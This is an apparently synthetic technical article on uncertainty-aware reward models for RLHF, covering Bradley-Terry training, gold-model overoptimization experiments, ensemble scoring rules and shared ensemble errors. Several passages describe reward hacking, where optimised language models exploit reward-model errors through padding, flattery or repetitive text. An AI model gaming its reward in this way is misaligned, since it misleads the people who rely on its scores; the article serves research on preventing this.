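# Uncertainty-aware reward models trained on preference data in parts or as a stream

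## Learning rewards from comparisons, and the problem of scale

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for better responses. Developers need this number to train language models because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, can't be written as a formula. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, can usually say which of two responses is better even when they couldn't score either one. The training data are therefore comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

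An ordinary reward model gives only a score, while an uncertainty-aware one also estimates how wrong that score may be. Some of the best-understood ways of making this estimate need all the comparisons at once, but preference datasets have become too large to process that way, or keep growing while the model is in use.

### From comparisons to a score

Nearly every reward model rests on a formula from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to a rival y′ at

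P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

In practice r is a pretrained language model with a small extra output layer, the reward head, that outputs the reward. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the log loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. If the model scores the first response 1 higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the label prefers the first and 1.31 when it prefers the second. Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed label, so comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin hardly change them.

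### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of responses without changing any weights. Researchers measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original distribution, which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

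Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It looks for a model π with high expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The optimal policy π(y | x) is known to be proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. With λ = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000, whether that unit reflects a better response or an error in the reward model.

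### Reward hacking and the gold-model test

Reward hacking occurs when a language model raises its reward-model score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without a matching gain in true quality. Familiar examples are padding answers and flattering the user. The training procedure itself encourages this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while optimisation moves the language model towards responses unlike those in the set, where errors are more likely.

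Measuring this with people would take a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the substitute that most later work uses, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters that stands in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of these labels, and the rest were held out for testing. When they then optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

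The gold score depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n, it followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it with a run up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of simple noise. If the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent Gaussian noise Z, the expected true reward rises with the score, but more slowly, by a factor of Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). The measured gold score fell, however, so the errors must have had some other structure. If the noise variance is the same for every response, discounting the scores for it leaves their order unchanged, and best-of-n picks the same response. An uncertainty estimate can therefore help only if it varies between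 responses and is larger where the errors are larger.

The KL penalty may not be enough on its own. In the 2022 experiments it acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just stopped it sooner, though according to the paper this may depend on the settings. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the penalty does not directly address reward-model errors, and that moving far from the starting model is desirable when the improvement is certain.

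More data helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the 2022 proxies were barely better than chance. Four times as much fresh data improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same data brought no improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in a single training pass. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse. Under their theory, the KL divergence to which a policy is optimised should also grow only with log M. The theory treats the rewards of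 different responses as independent, so that a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. This is more pessimistic than is realistic, but the experiments do not rely on that assumption and show the same slow growth.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or disagreement in the labels. For example, if annotators are evenly split between two competent short poems about autumn, another thousand labels would only confirm the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. If a question is about a programming language that appears nowhere in the training data, the reward model has no basis for its score, even though annotators might be unanimous. A few hundred comparisons on that language would resolve this uncertainty.

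A reward model could return 0.5 for both pairs, so the predicted probability alone does not distinguish the two cases, but a distribution over models does. Let p be the probability that one candidate model gives to the label. The variance of the label is the sum of an epistemic part, Var(p), and an aleatoric part, the average of p(1 − p), both taken across the models. If two equally plausible models both give 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09.

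The standard Bradley–Terry assumption is that the reward function is fixed and all the randomness comes from the label. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, concludes that uncertainty about the reward itself is therefore purely epistemic. Some methods drop the assumption and give each response a noisy reward with its own variance, so their error bars have a different meaning from those of methods that keep it.

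### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if its numbers match what happens. A reward model is calibrated if, among the comparisons to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, the annotators prefer the indicated response 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |observed frequency in Bₘ − mean prediction in Bₘ|.

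Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to its choices in fifty comparisons and is right on forty of them, and gives 0.6 in another fifty and is right on thirty. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by nothing, so the average calibration error is 0.05. *RewardUQ* enters each comparison in both orders because the order of the responses is arbitrary. A model that always returns 0.5 then has a calibration error of zero even though it can't tell which response is better, so the calibration error means little without the accuracy.

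A low calibration error on held-out comparisons shows only that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated for responses like those in the training data, and optimisation leads away from such responses. It also doesn't test the error bar on the reward. *RewardUQ* tests error bars by checking whether the observed frequencies stay within the model's upper and lower bounds, but very wide bounds pass this test trivially.

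How annotators produce labels also matters. Hahami and colleagues object that training on hard labels treats a preference of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The objection is fair for labels made by thresholding, as in the 2022 gold-model experiments, where the team had to rescale the proxies afterwards for this reason. Log loss avoids this problem when labels occur at their natural frequency, because the true probability then minimises the loss.

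### Only differences count

Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′), the predicted probability or the loss. Comparisons therefore cannot determine C(x), which may differ for every prompt. This is harmless for a single reward model, because best-of-n still picks the same response, and normalising the probabilities cancels the factor exp(C(x)/λ) in the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

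The problem arises in an ensemble, where several models score the same response and a rule such as the mean or the minimum combines their scores. Suppose one member gives two responses the scores 2 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer the first response by 1 point, so they agree completely about the comparison. Yet the standard deviation of their scores for the first response is 2.1, which looks like serious disagreement, and the minimum is just the score from the member with the lower constant.

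Members must therefore be centred before they are compared. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. One can also subtract each member's mean score over a fixed set of responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting language model had an average reward of zero. This is enough for comparing averages, but the constants can still vary from prompt to prompt.

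The quantity that bears on a choice between two responses is the variance of the difference in reward. With r and r′ for the two rewards,

Var(r − r′) = Var(r) + Var(r′) − 2 Cov(r, r′).

In the example above, both variances and the covariance are 4.5, so the variance of the difference is zero, as it should be, because an uncertain constant enters all three terms and cancels. A method that reports only a separate error bar for each response leaves out the covariance. If a user then compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, as the probability bounds in *RewardUQ* do, the implied uncertainty about the difference is never too small but can be far too large, because two responses to one prompt usually share much of their error.

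### What "too large" means

The datasets in this field differ in size by more than a factor of 100. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four language models from a pool of seventeen answer each one, and had GPT-4 score the answers, which yielded 340,025 pairs. Most reward-model experiments use a reduced version with one pair per prompt, about 62,000 comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training language models, uses a preference mixture of about 273,000 comparisons for its 8-billion-parameter model. These come from several sources and include 96,911 comparisons between responses from other models and 19,444 that involve responses from the model under training. At the upper end, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on a curated 26 million.

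Fitting a reward model to that much data is routine. The loss is an average over comparisons, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, and memory use depends on the size of the batch, not the dataset. Liu and colleagues used the plain Bradley–Terry loss with batches of 10,240, so one pass over 26 million comparisons takes about 2,500 updates. Training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the weights, with no record of which other settings would have fitted the data equally well.

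More data alone does not remove the need for the missing information either. Going from 62,000 comparisons to 26 million raises the square root of log M by only about a quarter. The extra data must also be good. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to pass the best earlier open model.

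Scale becomes a problem when one wants a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions or parameters after seeing the data. It creates two obstacles that need different remedies.

One problem of scale is that the data cannot all go into a single computation. They may not fit in one machine's memory, they may be held by several organisations that will not pool them, or the method may scale badly. The standard example of a method that scales badly is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Exact inference from n comparisons requires the covariance between every pair of comparisons, which gives an n × n matrix, and factorising that matrix takes on the order of n³ operations. Because the labels follow a logistic model, the usual approximations repeat the factorisation several times.

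| Dataset | Comparisons | Memory for the matrix (8 bytes per entry) | Cost of one factorisation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, one pair per prompt | 62,000 | 31 gigabytes | 1 |
| Tulu 3 mixture, 8B | 273,000 | 600 gigabytes | 85 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, curated | 26 million | 5.4 petabytes | 74 million |

The first row fits on a large server, but the last is too large for any exact method of this kind. Splitting the data into K equal parts reduces the total to K · (n/K)³ = n³/K² operations, so using a hundred parts cuts the work by a factor of ten thousand.

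The other obstacle is that comparisons arrive over time, from users after deployment or from annotators judging the responses of a changing language model. Privacy rules or storage costs may mean that the system can process each comparison only once. A method for data stored in parts can process the parts in parallel and return to earlier ones, but a streaming method cannot revisit earlier comparisons. Annotators' preferences may also drift as the data arrives.

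### How posteriors combine

For both situations there is an exact rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines. Let θ be the parameters of the reward model, p(θ) the prior, and D₁, …, D_K the parts. Assume that the parts are independent given θ, so that the likelihood of all the data is the product of the likelihoods of the parts:

p(θ | D₁, …, D_K) ∝ p(θ) · p(D₁ | θ) · … · p(D_K | θ).

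Bayes' theorem for a single part says that p(θ | D_k) ∝ p(D_k | θ) · p(θ), and hence that p(D_k | θ) ∝ p(θ | D_k) / p(θ). Substituting this for every part gives

p(θ | D₁, …, D_K) ∝ p(θ | D₁) · … · p(θ | D_K) / p(θ)^(K−1).

Each of K machines can compute a posterior from its own part of the preference data, and a coordinator can combine these posteriors without access to the comparisons. The coordinator multiplies them and divides the product by the prior K − 1 times, because each posterior includes the prior once and so the product includes it K times.

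Leaving out the division causes a serious error when the parts are small. Multiplying Gaussian densities adds their precisions, where precision is one over the variance. Suppose a single parameter has prior precision 1 and each of a hundred parts contributes 0.1. The correct posterior precision is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. Each part's posterior has precision 1.1, so their product has precision 110, which makes the standard deviation more than three times too small. Dividing out the 99 extra copies of the prior subtracts 99 from the precision and gives the correct value of 11.

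For a stream, the same algebra runs in sequence:

p(θ | D₁, …, D_k) ∝ p(D_k | θ) · p(θ | D₁, …, D_(k−1)).

The posterior from each update becomes the prior for the next. The system can therefore delete a comparison once it has updated on it, and the order in which comparisons arrive does not affect the final result.

The independence assumption can fail when comparisons share answers. In the full UltraFeedback data, the six possible pairs per prompt all come from the same four scored answers, so one misjudged answer can corrupt three comparisons. Treating those three as independent observations makes the posterior too narrow. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same part at least stops the error from spreading across parts. Using earlier results to choose which pairs to label next does no harm, because the new label still depends only on the pair and on θ, but filtering on the labels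 themselves does. In the large-scale stage of their curation, Liu and colleagues kept a pair without further checks if the current best reward model agreed with its label. Such data will look more consistent with the earlier data than fresh labels would.

The rule is also exact only for exact posteriors over the full set of parameters. Multiplying the parts' predictions for one response at a time, as committees of Gaussian processes do, is an approximation. Even a linear reward head has no closed-form posterior under the logistic likelihood, and the usual Gaussian approximation depends on the point it is built around, which differs from part to part. On a stream, each approximate posterior becomes the prior for the next step, so its error carries over. For a neural network with billions of weights, nobody can write down or store the posterior, and the most common substitute is to train several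 reward models and measure how much their scores disagree.

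## Penalising disagreement within an ensemble

The members of an ensemble fit the same comparisons about equally well. Where they disagree about a new response, the data do not determine its reward, so a cautious system could lower that response's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, October 2023) reports the first systematic test of whether this penalty prevents reward hacking in language models. Its models are tiny by current standards, but later work still uses its scoring rules as baselines.

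### Three scoring rules

Let R₁, …, R_k be the scores that k members give to one response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning them into a single reward:

- the mean, μ = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ
- the minimum, minᵢ Rᵢ, which the literature often calls worst-case optimisation
- the variance penalty, μ − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − μ)², or uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

From here on, λ is the weight on the variance and β the weight on the KL penalty. The minimum and the variance make sense only if the members' rewards have been centred first.

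Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, while all ten score a rival response 1. The first response ranks higher by mean score (1.4 to 1), but the rival ranks higher by minimum score (1 to −1). The first response's scores have a variance of 1.44, so the rival also ranks higher under the variance penalty once λ exceeds 0.28.

The mean offers limited protection, because if one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the average still rises by 2. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no parameter to tune. However, a single member that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low score. The variance penalty lies between the two, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score.

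### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model test of Gao and colleagues, but used open models. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the language model being optimised had 1.4 billion. The language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one.

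Human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases or more, so the team also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated some with 35%. An ensemble usually had five members, all trained for five passes over the same comparisons. They differed only in the reward head's random initial weights and the order of the data. The team chose not to split the data among the members, reasoning that members trained on less data are less accurate. This trade-off matters again when the data have to be split.

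The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. (The abstract gives the gain as up to 70%.) The minimum and the variance penalty showed no reward hacking, but the mean showed some under noisy labels. With clean labels, hacking was hard to observe within this range of n, so there was little to prevent.

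Percentage gains in a gold score are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The paper also reports how often each ensemble's final response beat that of a single reward model. In the noisy best-of-n test with 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean won 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72.3% and the variance penalty 73.8%. Averaging accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and penalising disagreement added at most 1.5 percentage points at these sizes.

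The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for language models. Against single 1.3-billion-parameter reward models trained on noisy labels, the ensemble mean had a win rate of 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. With 7-million-parameter models, the win rates were 50.8% and 59.0%. The standard deviations across the five single models were between 3 and 4 percentage points.

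Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced reward hacking in PPO but did not stop it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, both methods stopped it without notably lowering the gold score, and a run extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps remained stable. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2) to prevent hacking, and its final gold score was much lower.

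During PPO, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised the mean of the noisily trained members, as its responses shifted towards ones on which the members disagreed more. Under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%. The penalty therefore limited disagreement, which it directly targets. These measurements do not show that large variances coincided with large errors, and the gold scores provide only indirect evidence of that.

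Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually made little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Validation loss was a poor guide to robustness. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss resisted reward hacking, while others with lower losses did not. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it is vulnerable to reward hacking.

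The sample outputs show what the gold score does and does not capture. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a less repetitive answer but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

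### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their rules by analogy with other areas of machine learning. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules follow from a single formula. Their paper contains no experiments.

They treat the reward of a response as a random variable r with distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score equal probability. An imagined adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays a charge of β times the KL divergence between them. The cautious reward r̃ is the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

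r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The minimum is at Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution shifts weight towards low rewards. Since log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C, the charge β · KL(Q* ‖ p) equals −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q*[r] cancels the first term and leaves

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

with the expectation taken under p. In finance this quantity is the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the mean.

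A series expansion shows how the rules fit in:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here σ² is the variance of r, κ₃ measures skewness (negative when there is a tail of low scores) and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are. As β grows, every term after the mean vanishes. If p is Gaussian, the terms after the second are zero, and the result is exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For small β it is easier to take the lowest score out of the logarithm:

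r̃ = R_min − β log( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−(Rᵢ − R_min)/β) ).

As β approaches zero, the terms for members above the minimum vanish from the sum. The logarithm tends to a constant, so its product with β tends to zero and r̃ tends to the minimum.

The earlier disputed response, with eight scores of 2 and two of −1, shows how far the rules can diverge. Its mean is still 1.4. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k − 1 instead of k, which gives a sample variance of 1.6.

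| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −6.6 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −78.6 |

At β = 1 the variance penalty is slightly too small, because it doesn't account for the skew towards low scores. At β = 0.1 it brings the combined score down to −6.6, although no member scored the response below −1. The exact formula can't give a result below the lowest member's score. With the variance penalty, the result for these ten scores falls below that minimum whenever β is less than a third.

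A strong variance penalty can even reverse a ranking on which all members agree. Suppose five members score one response 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and all score another response 0. The sample variance for the first response is 0.625, so with λ = 5 its penalised reward is 2 − 3.125 = −1.125, and the second response ranks higher although every member scores it lower. More generally, with the variance as Coste and colleagues define it, raising a member's score lowers the penalised reward if that score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. Under the exact formula, raising a score always raises r̃.

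A value of −6.6 is indefensible if the members' scores are the whole distribution. It could be defended if they are a small sample from a Gaussian posterior, because that posterior extends below the lowest observed score and a very cautious adversary would exploit the tail. However, eight identical scores and two low ones don't look Gaussian.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ from the KL weight β, which would leave one fewer parameter to tune, though they acknowledge that the two weights play different roles and need not be equal. In the 2023 experiments, the variance penalty used λ = 0.5 with β = 0.01 in PPO, whereas the formula would give λ = 50, so the success of those runs is evidence for a mild penalty.

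The same paper derives a version of the formula with the signs reversed, +β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. This version comes from treating the KL-penalised objective as Bayesian inference and averaging exp(r/β) over the uncertainty in r. If one instead averages the objective itself, the uncertainty has no effect and using the mean reward is optimal. Penalising uncertainty is therefore an additional choice, justified by the argument that the distribution p may be wrong and that optimisation will lead to responses for which it is wrong.

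### Estimating a variance from five scores

The variance penalty also needs a good estimate of the variance, which a handful of members cannot provide. If the scores of the k members are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the relative standard error of the sample variance is √(2/(k − 1)). For five members this is 71%, as Hahami and colleagues point out. It is 100% for three members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 20% requires 51 members.

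With five members and a true variance of 1, nine in ten variance estimates fall between about 0.18 and 2.4, so one response can easily receive a penalty several times that of another equally uncertain response. A large λ magnifies the problem. If the true variance is 0.5 and λ is 5, the correct penalty is 2.5 points, but the estimated penalty typically falls between 0.4 and 5.9. Optimisation then favours responses on which the five members happen to agree.

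Using the exact formula does not solve this. With a small sample, it is too optimistic on average because the lowest rewards are often missing, and when β is small, a single low score determines the result. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles because higher moments are even harder to estimate. Given their example, that advice is safe only when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, or when λ is set separately.

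The 71% figure also assumes that members are independent draws from the posterior. Members that share a pretrained model and a dataset may all make the same mistake, and adding more such members would not reveal it.

### Later tests

By 2025 the three rules had become standard baselines for new methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used them with five reward models and chose λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the minimum and the variance penalty, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applied all three to reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison with its learned variances. The minimum is also used in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the log-ratio between the trained and the starting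 model as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest implicit reward across several models, after subtracting an average for the same prompt from each model's reward.

Repetitions of the original study had less favourable results. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) followed the 2023 procedure with 3,000 steps of PPO under several KL penalties. Policies trained against ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty began reward hacking early and ended with low gold scores. Policies trained on the ensemble mean did better, which the paper attributes to the other rules being too conservative.

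Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a penalised ensemble on summarising Reddit posts and following AlpacaFarm instructions. The ensemble had three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total number of parameters similar. It subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

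| Task and language model | Before optimisation | Single reward model | Penalised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

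The ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four summarisation settings. It did better on instructions, the data that Coste and colleagues had used, but there the single model made the language model worse and the ensemble only kept it about where it started.

This test puts the ensemble at a disadvantage by using only three members, which is few for estimating a spread and few by the evidence of the 2023 study. Four of the six ensemble results also come from a single run. However, the small size of the members does not seem to explain the ensemble's poor results. When Ono and colleagues used three members of 1 billion parameters for the Pythia 1B summaries, the result was 5.9%. An independent judge from another model family also ranked the ensemble below the single reward model in that setting.

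Both papers propose competing methods, so the researchers had no particular reason to get the best results from the ensemble, although Ono and colleagues did select every method's settings by its gold-model win rate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares the rules with one another on a task that has a true answer. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and combinations of five existing evaluators picked one solution for each problem. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced how much the chosen solution's score overstated its quality.

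The method of combining scores made little difference. The mean picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. This is a narrow test because the language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, but the result agrees with the best-of-n win rates from 2023, in which the mean was close to the more cautious rules.

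On this evidence, the benefit of averaging several reward models has held up better than that of penalising their disagreement. The penalty's original advantage in PPO did not recur in the 2025 repetition or the 2026 summarisation tests. These results do not establish what happens with much larger reward models, because the largest ensemble members that Ono and colleagues used had about 1.5 billion parameters, hardly more than the largest in 2023.

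Compute remains an obstacle at larger sizes, because each member needs its own training run and has to score every response. Some designs reduce the compute needed by letting the members share one language model. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises two of these, one with several linear reward heads and one with small trainable adapters, and cites a comparison in which the adapters resisted reward hacking better.

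Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining the reward models on new labels, as they would with a stream of comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still described ensembles with cautious scoring as promising, but found no systematic study of reward hacking under repeated retraining.

Ono and colleagues print a summary that shows how a penalised ensemble can fail. Given a post by a teenager who wanted to turn a girl down gently, the policy trained against the ensemble wrote that it didn't know how to let her down, then used the word "help" twelve times. The gold model scored this at −16.6, against −0.4 for the human summary. A penalty on disagreement can discourage such text only if at least one member gives it a low score.

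## Errors that all ensemble members share

A penalty on disagreement misses any error that all ensemble members share. How much of the total error it misses depends on what the members have in common. They usually share the pretrained language model, the comparisons and most of the training procedure.

### Copies of one pretrained model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) examined whether the members of an ensemble disagree more when the ensemble's errors are larger. Their reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts. All members of an ensemble started as copies of the same language model, which had 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new, randomly initialised reward head and trained all its parameters on human comparisons. For each member, they also randomly gave each comparison a fixed weight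 of 0 or 2, so each member was trained on about half of the data.

The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. But a well-calibrated ensemble can still make large errors on individual comparisons. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 comparisons, and the true probability is 0.5 for half of them and 0.9 for the rest. On average, 70 of the labels will favor the response the ensemble rates higher, so the calibration error is zero, yet every prediction is off by 0.2. A useful estimate of epistemic uncertainty would identify the comparisons with the largest errors.

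Checking this requires the true probabilities, which human labels do not supply. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human data and treated it as an oracle. They drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities, trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these labels, and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. A correlation of 0.36 means that the variance accounted for about 13% of the variation in the error ranking. Randomly reweighting the data made no significant difference.

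Even this result may be generous. Any mistake that the ensemble shared with the oracle did not count as an error.

The same weakness appeared in active learning, in which a system chooses comparisons for people to label next. A 417-million-parameter ensemble repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and selected one for labelling, until it had 4,096 labels. One method selected the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, which favours pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty. Selecting the comparison with the highest variance between members should avoid this problem, as should Thompson sampling, which uses the preferences predicted by one randomly chosen member. None of the three methods produced significantly more accurate reward models than random selection.

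Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that a similar variance-based method helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, and speculated from the trend in their results that using thousands of members might also be enough. They tested neither idea, and cautioned that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on summaries.

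### Changing the pretraining seed

In December 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. For each task, the team then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. An ensemble of five could therefore take all its members from one pretraining run or one member from each of five runs.

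The reward models covered three tasks. Those for summarising Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue learned from human comparisons, while those for summarising news articles accurately learned to judge whether one text supports another.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data, but they often chose different responses when selecting the best of many. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models from different runs.

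Models from the same pretraining run also tended to share overestimates. One 3-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it picked as the best of 64. Other models from its pretraining run scored them 2.63, and models from different runs scored them 2.35. Changing only the fine-tuning seed revealed 0.25 points of overestimation, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed when the pretraining seed also changed. Even 2.35 may be too high, because all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

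The extra diversity made ensembles more effective. For each prompt, the system used the mean score of five ensemble members to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The table below gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting language model.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single reward model | Five members, one pretraining run | Five members, five pretraining runs |
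|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

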